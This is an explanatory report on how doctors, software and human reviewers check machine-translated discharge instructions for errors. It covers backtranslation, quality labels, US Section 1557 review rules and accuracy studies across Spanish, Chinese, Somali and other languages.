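The quality labels explain much of the gap. Nine of the 28 translations could have caused moderate harm or worse, and the model gave only two of them its lowest label. It rated two others "consistent". Both high-harm sentences got the middle label, which doesn't sound alarming, and no more than about half of the doctors refused to share each one. The epilepsy sentence got the lowest label, and 80 percent refused to share it. The doctors seem to have followed the labels sensibly, but the labels came from a model trained to predict general translation quality, and a translation can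 keep most of a sentence's meaning but lose the number of tablets.

Backtranslation did well on harmful errors but hardly changed the overall score, which suggests that it also led doctors to reject some good translations. The researchers' sample question shows how this could happen. The original told a patient that they had lost consciousness "after getting an IV placed", and the backtranslation was "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The quality model rated the Chinese translation "consistent", but a doctor who saw only the odd English might well have rejected it.

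The doctors preferred quality labels, which caught fewer dangerous errors than backtranslation. They rated their confidence in using the labels at work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for backtranslation. Unlike a label, a backtranslation full of clumsy English makes the translation software look bad.

These results don't quite match those of Ki and colleagues, whose participants improved with backtranslation and hardly at all with highlights. One reason could be that a label in plain English is easier to use than coloured highlights on foreign words. Another could be that backtranslation from Spanish was more accurate than from Chinese and raised fewer false alarms. Mehandru and colleagues also used only 28 sentences, so two or three unusual ones could have shifted their averages. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining labels with backtranslation. A doctor could then hold back any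 translation with a low label or a backtranslation that changes a fact.

### How the return step hides an error or adds one

A backtranslation is the product of two translations, and the doctor sees only the result of the second. In 2016, a hospital team in Arizona tested whether that matters. The team asked clinicians to type examples of instructions they typically give patients, and put 100 of these through Google Translate into Spanish and back into English. Bilingual raters then judged whether the Spanish and the returned English were each safe. An instruction counted as unsafe if any of four raters thought it could harm a patient.

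| | Returned English looked unsafe | Returned English looked safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish unsafe | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Spanish safe | 2 | 89 | 91 |

Backtranslation flagged three of the nine unsafe translations, a recall of 33 percent. Two of its five warnings were false alarms, so its precision was 60 percent.

One of the six hidden errors involved a dose. The original English allowed 400–600 mg of ibuprofen or 650–1000 mg of acetaminophen. The Spanish named both drugs and then listed both doses, so a patient could not tell which dose belonged to which drug. When the software translated the Spanish back into English, it put each dose next to the right drug again. A doctor who trusted that English version would have given the patient the unclear Spanish.

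Translation software is good at this kind of repair because it tends to produce a sensible reading of any input. Spanish readers take the untranslated "once" for eleven, but the software could treat it as a stray English word and return "once a day", which would hide the error.

The opposite also happened in Arizona. The Spanish translation of an instruction to take Trental and vitamin E three times daily was correct, but translating it back into English produced "Take vitamin E trental and three times a day". A doctor relying on that English would have withheld a good translation or reworded a sentence that needed no change. She cannot tell from the English which of the two translation steps went wrong.

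Critics have long objected that a faithful return doesn't prove that the text in the middle was faithful. *M-GATE* cites a 2005 paper by Somers that makes this objection, and a 2010 paper that partly defended the method by showing that the quality of the round trip correlates with the quality of the first step. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on operating manuals for farm machinery, describes more recent evidence that may explain why both sides have a case. Scores based on meaning agreed well with human ratings when researchers compared whole translation systems, but only weakly for single sentences. A hospital could therefore use round trips to choose between two products, but they are a weak check on the doctor's one sentence.

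In *ASKQE*, Ki and colleagues argue that a good translation system is unlikely to hide errors when translating back, and that at worst it will add some, which makes the user too cautious. The ibuprofen instruction is a clear exception, but the argument may be right for many of the errors that matter most. "Tres veces al día" has only one sensible reading, so it should come back as "three times a day" nearly every time. The Spanish that software corrects in backtranslation tends to be ambiguous or badly formed, and a patient has some chance of noticing that it is odd. If this holds generally, backtranslation works best on the errors patients are least able to catch themselves, which are wrong facts in fluent sentences.

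The Arizona result and the result for the doctors who judged Chinese translations also conflict less than they seem to. The Arizona counts come from bilingual raters, who rated the backtranslations safe 98.7 percent of the time on average. Readers who knew only English rated the same backtranslations safe 92.5 percent of the time. They might have caught more than three of the nine, but also raised more false alarms. Translation software has also changed a great deal since 2016. Better software should add fewer errors when translating back into English, but it could also be better at guessing what a muddled sentence was supposed to mean.

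### Rewording until it looks right

A sender who sees a problem in the backtranslation can reword the original and translate it again. Short sentences without jargon help. In Arizona, instructions that named a medicine or used more complex language were more likely to become unsafe when translated into Spanish.

Rewording a message until it comes back correctly can create false confidence. Both *INVAR-Agri* and Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people used machine translation for a practical task, such as booking a hotel room, in a language they didn't know. Backtranslation made them more confident in their messages but didn't make the translations better. If the doctor tries five wordings and keeps the first one that comes back correctly, she may have found a good translation, or one with an error that backtranslation hides.

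For doses, reusing a stored translation may be better than translating afresh each time. A hospital can have a professional translate "Inject ___ mg once daily" and store the result, so that the doctor only fills in the number. This works for common instructions, but unusual ones would still go through the software.

### Letting software do the comparing

A hospital that translates hundreds of sheets a day might prefer a program that compares the answers and decides which sheets to hold. The *ASKQE* program scores each pair of answers by how many words they share, then averages the scores over all the questions. In the doctor's example, the answers about the amount and the place match perfectly and score 1. "Once daily" and "three times daily" share one word, out of two in the first answer and three in the second, which gives 0.4 on the usual measure of overlap. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.4)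 / 3 = 0.8, which looks like the score of a good translation. The average hides the most useful information in the table, the wrong dose, which a person reading the table would see at once.

The researchers tested the scores on biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked naturally occurring errors. A program, not a person, accepted or rejected each translation based on its score. The best of several ways of scoring the same answers matched the translators' marks 75.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.85 percent for a score that simply compared the original with the backtranslation and about 60 to 64 percent for the quality estimation models. But scoring those answers with a different similarity measure gave 63.77 percent, no better than the best quality estimation model.

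The scores also differed only slightly between good and bad translations, averaging 0.736 for those without a marked error and 0.688 for those with a critical error. In a separate test with inserted errors, the method had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". If a doctor writes that a patient should return for "severe" pain and the translation says "very severe", the patient could stay at home too long.

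A program can still help decide what a reviewer should read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The program translated the English back into Pali and looked for wording that had been lost. The 20 percent of passages that looked riskiest contained 67.1 percent of the major errors, and 23.2 percent of those passages had a major error. The sample had unusually many risky passages, so the figures would be different on an ordinary text.

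A simpler score, based partly on how unusual the original passage was, did slightly better without backtranslation. It caught 147 major errors, while backtranslation caught 139, and 128 errors were caught by both. Combining the two raised recall only to 72.5 percent. Backtranslation does provide information about errors, but other checks may already provide most of it.

### What the patient can do

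The patient can't use backtranslation, because she has no original to compare the result with. If she translates "tres veces al día" into English and back into Spanish, she gets "tres veces al día" again. The match would reassure her, but it shows only that the software is consistent.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how little recipients of a translation can do alone. In the study, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read her Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures showed the place she described. In one message, she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested the other picture, a wall of sticky notes.

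Visitors who knew no Spanish, or only some, chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Those who knew none didn't rate clumsy translations, such as "a bristle instrument", as worse, although English speakers had noticed the clumsiness in an earlier check. The researchers conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were sure of them. After losing points because of a misleading translation, people more often tried to compare the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those without good Spanish.

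It was a low-stakes game, and a patient might read more carefully, but care can't make up for not knowing the language. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) quotes a patient navigator, who helps patients with limited English through the health system, as saying that AI translation tools "really only work for bilingual people".

Carpuat and colleagues note that highlighting key words in both the original and the translation has helped people understand difficult translations, and they recommend making it easy to compare the two texts side by side. A patient who knows a little English could then notice "once" in the original and question "tres" ("three") in the translation, but side-by-side texts would not help a patient who knows no English.

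Ki and colleagues suggest adapting the question table. The patient would need questions and answers in Spanish, some from her sheet and some from the doctor's original. The original is in English, so software would have to translate it again, and the patient would be comparing two machine translations of the same sentence. If both contained the same mistake, the table would show a match. Nobody has tested this version with patients. It would probably still catch errors that only one system makes, and the patient could at least read what she was comparing.

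The more promising checks involve both people. For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (2022), Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi interviewed 20 American clinicians about how they communicate with patients when they don't share a language. Many used teach-back, in which patients explain the plan in their own words. Several had learned not to accept a simple yes, because patients often say yes to a doctor out of politeness or deference and then tell the nurse they didn't understand.

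Teach-back through the same software can hide an error, as it can with an interpreting app. One family doctor in the interviews avoided this problem because she had no software or interpreter for Marshallese, a Pacific language. She mimed and drew the instructions, then had the patient mime them back and draw what they had understood. The doctor with the liraglutide sheet could ask her patient to draw a day from morning to night and mark each injection. If the patient draws three syringes, the doctor will see the error without having to read Spanish.

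## Human review of machine-translated hospital instructions

A doctor who can't read the Spanish version of a discharge sheet can send it to someone who reads both languages. In the United States, federal rules require this review for most machine-translated medical instructions. The reviewer has the full original and can compare the two versions line by line before the patient sees either. This is easier than the job of a second interpreter in court, who has to check speech as it happens. But the patient may want to go home before the reviewer has finished, or even started.

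### When a translator must review the text

The requirement comes from the rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised in 2024. These rules apply to virtually everyone in the US health system, according to Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

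- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A discharge sheet that lists a dose clearly meets the second condition, and most discharge sheets also meet the third. A cafeteria menu probably meets none of the conditions. An appointment reminder is harder to classify, because the language is simple but a wrong date could make the patient miss a scan.

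A qualified translator must have shown that they can read and write both languages. They must also translate accurately and impartially, without omissions or additions, and follow translators' ethics. In its December 2024 letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, the HHS Office for Civil Rights warned that an employee's claim to be proficient is not enough. A nurse who grew up speaking Spanish therefore can't approve an instruction sheet on that basis alone. But the definition doesn't name an exam or certificate, so a hospital has to decide what counts as proof, often for a language that none of its managers can read.

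The rule also doesn't specify what a review involves. A translator could compare every line with the English, or read only the translation and fix whatever sounds wrong. The second method would miss an error such as "three times a day" where the doctor wrote "once". The rule sets no deadline either. Language help must be "accurate and timely", but in the Federal Register (2024) HHS declined to define "timely" because no single definition would suit every situation.

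Before HHS adopted the rule, some commenters asked it to require that a translator check every machine translation and that hospitals tell patients when a machine had translated something. One described a state health department's website on which "the vaccine is not required" had become "the vaccine is not necessary" in Spanish. Insurers and other providers replied that machine translation could reduce costs. HHS kept the three conditions for requiring review. For translations that need no review, it recommended, but did not require, warning patients about possible errors.

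A good argument for the narrower rule is that translators who had to check every menu would have less time to check doses. But the vaccine sentence is short and contains no technical terms, and a translator will see it only if somebody first realises that accuracy is essential.

The 2024 letter, which is not binding, allows for emergencies. An ambulance crew with no other language help may use translation software while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation "as soon as practicable". This check comes too late to change what the crew did, but it could still catch a mistranslated allergy before the hospital relies on it.

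Two recent legal changes have left the review requirement in place. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, as the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) announced in June. In July 2026 HHS stopped enforcing Title VI, a 1964 civil rights law, against policies that have discriminatory effects but no discriminatory intent. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that this change applies only to Title VI.

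Enforcement may still weaken. A hospital that skips human review of translations to save money usually doesn't intend to discriminate, so its patients can no longer rely on Title VI and must use Section 1557 instead. HHS investigates complaints and conducts its own compliance reviews, but a patient whose instruction sheet is fluent but wrong sees no reason to complain.

### One discharge sheet on a Friday evening

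In this invented example, a six-year-old boy is ready to leave hospital after an asthma attack. His mother reads Somali but very little English. At five o'clock the doctor finishes a 243-word instruction sheet, the median length in the sample Martos and colleagues studied. The sheet includes the lines "Give 4 puffs every 4 hours for 2 days. After that, give 4 puffs if he wheezes."

The software produces a Somali version in seconds but leaves out the second sentence. The remaining text looks like a complete instruction. If the boy wheezes the following week, his mother won't know from the sheet that she should use the inhaler again.

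The hospital sends both versions to a translation company. The reviewer sees that the Somali has one sentence where the English has two, and adds the missing one. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), professionals took an average of 7.1 minutes to correct machine translations of texts that averaged 75 words. If the time rises in proportion to length, correcting this sheet would take about 23 minutes, compared with 55 for translating it from scratch.

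However, the sheet also has to wait in a queue, and the mother wants to take her son home at six o'clock. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals may get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but that it more often takes several days.

The nurse could give the mother the unreviewed Somali sheet, but this would probably break the rule. A slow Friday evening is not much like the ambulance crew's emergency. The rule lets patients refuse language help, but it does not mention waiving the review. The nurse could also hand over only the English sheet, which she can't read.

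It would be better to call an interpreter, go through the English sheet aloud, and ask the boy's mother to explain the plan in her own words. She could take notes in Somali. The reviewed translation would follow on Monday, and somebody would have to make sure it reached her and didn't just stay in the hospital's files.

If the nurse had already given her the unreviewed version, she would now have two official-looking sheets with different instructions. The hospital should then phone her through an interpreter, tell her which line has changed and ask her to throw the old sheet away. Printing the date and time on each version would help her tell them apart.

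### How accurate translations are before review

Estimates of the risk to patients vary widely. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translations of emergency department instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. At least 90 percent of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, but fewer were in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6 percent or less.

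At 90 percent accuracy per sentence, a sheet of 20 sentences would have only about a 12 percent chance of being fully accurate if errors fell at random. The rate of harmful errors can be much lower than the rate of inaccuracies because most inaccuracies are harmless.

Martos and colleagues found far more serious errors when they tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 real discharge sheets from a children's hospital in Seattle, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators scored the machine's version and a professional's version of each section without knowing which was which. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of the machine's faulty sections a reviewer would have to fix, without adding new errors, to match the professional translations.

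| Language | Machine: sections with an impactful error | Professional: sections with an impactful error | Share a reviewer would need to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 67% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 62% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 86% |

In Spanish, the machine translation already matched the professionals on this measure. For the Somali translation to match them, a reviewer would have to fix six of every seven faulty sections, which is closer to retranslating the sheet than to proofreading it.

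A surprisingly high 59 percent of the professionally translated Chinese sheets contained at least one impactful error, compared with 88 percent of the machine-translated ones. Either professional translation is less safe than hospitals assume or the scorers were strict. Strict scoring could also explain much of the gap between the Seattle team's 52 percent for Chinese and the 6 percent reported by Kong and colleagues, although the two teams also used different software and instructions. Only two people scored each language, so comparisons between the machine and the professionals are more reliable than comparisons between languages.

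Published studies test older software than is now available. In a 2026 study by Carreras Tartak and colleagues, reviewers judged Spanish translations accurate, but the study used Claude Sonnet 3.5 on instructions from the second half of 2024. Another 2026 study, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, covers Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, using the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate from September 2024. Today's models probably make fewer errors. A hospital would still need to test its own system in each language, because accuracy in Spanish has not reliably predicted accuracy in other languages.

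### What editing by a professional adds

Brewster and colleagues compared three ways of translating 20 short texts from a children's hospital into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish. In the first, ChatGPT-4o translated each text with no human editing. In the second, a professional edited ChatGPT's version. In the third, a different professional translated the English from scratch.

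The 42 evaluators were professional translators, clinicians and family caregivers, all fluent in the language they judged. They saw the English beside each translation but did not know who or what had produced it. They preferred the edited machine translation 46.5 percent of the time and the professional translation written from scratch 28.4 percent of the time. In the remaining cases they chose ChatGPT's unedited version or had no preference.

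Editing also took less than half as long on average, 7.1 minutes against 16.8, but the saving varied by language.

| Language | Editing ChatGPT's version (minutes) | Translating from scratch (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |

For Armenian, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Evaluators rated the overall quality of ChatGPT's Armenian at only 2.4 out of 5, so the editor had a lot to correct. The edited version scored 3.9, compared with 3.6 for translation from scratch.

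These ratings are averages, so a single dangerous line might not show up in them. The evaluators agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian. The study used just 20 texts, and the same company supplied both the editors and the translators.

### Do reviewers catch fluent errors or approve by habit?

The Armenian result shows that at least one reviewer did far more than approve ChatGPT's translation. The Somali result is less reassuring. Evaluators also gave ChatGPT's Somali some of the lowest ratings, but editing it took only 3.9 minutes per text, about a third of the time for Armenian. The edited Somali scored below the professional translation for completeness and fluency, and Somali was the only language in which evaluators did not prefer the edited version.

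One explanation for the speed of the Somali editing is that the editor accepted too much of the machine's text. But editors also work at different speeds, and the edited Somali scored about as well as the professional version for meaning and risk of harm. The Arabic editing was even faster, and the result matched professional quality overall. Still, a hospital should look into it when a reviewer gets through a poor translation unusually quickly.

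Brewster and colleagues name over-reliance on the output as a risk of human review, but they report ratings and times, not the share of ChatGPT's errors that the editors missed. Their editors also worked on a small set of texts for a study, while someone who reviews instruction sheets every day has more opportunity to develop bad habits.

Better software may make those habits worse, because a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to look closely, and the remaining errors will probably be in fluent sentences. Reviewers of Somali translations, by contrast, find errors throughout and may get tired of fixing them, but they have little reason to assume that the next line is correct.

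A hospital can measure a reviewer's vigilance by planting errors in copies of old sheets and mixing them in with the reviewer's real work. Suppose it plants 20 errors in a month and the reviewer catches 17, a recall of 85 percent. With so few errors, the reviewer's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent, so the hospital would need several months of results for a more precise estimate. It would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

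Reviewers could also mark every dose, time and warning in the English before they look at the translation. This makes omissions easier to find, because the reviewer is looking for specific items instead of waiting for a sentence to seem odd. Software can help by listing the numbers in both versions, which would reveal a "15" that became "50" but not a missing condition such as "if he wheezes".

### Labels that tell patients whether anyone checked

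HHS recommends that hospitals warn patients about possible errors when a machine translation does not need review, so the advice applies to the translations that matter least. In an emergency, a patient may briefly have to rely on an unreviewed translation about their treatment, and the 2024 letter doesn't mention a warning for that case. It would make more sense to label any translation that nobody has reviewed yet, especially if the law requires a review.

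The label "This translation may contain errors" doesn't give the boy's mother much to act on. She can't tell which line might be wrong, and she may distrust the correct dose as much as the incomplete instruction. A more useful label would read, "No translator has checked this sheet. Call this number before giving the first dose. An interpreter is free." A professional could translate that label once into each language, so the warning would not depend on the software.

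Hospitals already have to give patients a notice about free language help along with their discharge papers. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that the notice must be available in English and at least the 15 languages that people with limited English most commonly speak in the state. It explains how to get help, but patients can't tell from it whether they need help with a particular set of discharge instructions.

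A "reviewed" label can also mislead patients, who will reasonably assume that someone compared the whole translation with the doctor's final instructions. If the doctor changes a dose after the review and the Somali sheet is updated, the software should remove the label until a translator has checked the change. The label could also give the date of the review and the reviewer's name or staff number, so the hospital can trace any error.

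It is unclear how patients respond to either label. Brewster and colleagues hid the origin of every translation from their evaluators. This made the comparison fair, but it means the study can't show whether people read a sheet differently when they know a machine translated it. An easy test would be to give people the same sheet with different labels, include one wrong instruction, and count how many in each group call the number.

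### Delay, cost and the English-only sheet

At the average speeds in Brewster and colleagues' study, a translator could edit about 68 of the short machine-translated texts in eight hours, or translate about 29 from scratch. Patients would notice the time saved only if it shortened the queue. If a hospital used it to employ fewer translators, the boy's mother would wait as long as before.

Translating templates in advance could also save time. Of the 34 sheets in Seattle, 27 consisted entirely of standard text. The researchers avoided picking the same template twice, so the share may be higher in everyday use. A professional could translate each template once, and reviewers could spend their time on what doctors write for individual patients. Someone would have to update the translation whenever the English template changed.

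Many patients now get no translation at all. Lopez and colleagues write that discharge instructions "are rarely translated in time", as quoted in Slator's article *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare*. Many hospitals had no way to get written translations, so emergency staff turned to Google Translate, according to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021).

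Someone who reads no English gets no instructions from an English sheet. Given the error rates in Seattle, an unreviewed Spanish translation would be much better, but an unreviewed Somali one could easily be worse, because it may give the mother false instructions. With the English sheet, she at least knows she needs help to read it.

The rule doesn't distinguish between the two languages. It may also give hospitals a reason to provide instructions only in English, because it is stricter about how they translate than about when they must. A hospital that hands out an unreviewed translation of a dose has plainly broken the rule, but one that provides only English can argue that an interpreter's spoken explanation was a reasonable step. HHS would judge that case by case. But patients forget much of what they hear, and the boy's mother may need the instructions during the night.

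One alternative would be to let hospitals give patients a clearly labelled draft in languages where the hospitals' own tests show few harmful errors, provided that a translator checks it within a day and someone phones the patient about any important change. For Spanish, this would probably prevent more harm than making patients wait or sending them home with only English instructions. Hospitals might hand over the drafts and never have them reviewed, so they would have to record when each review took place and let HHS inspect the records. For Somali, the error rates are too high for this to be safe, and the hospital would need an interpreter that evening and a translator soon afterwards.
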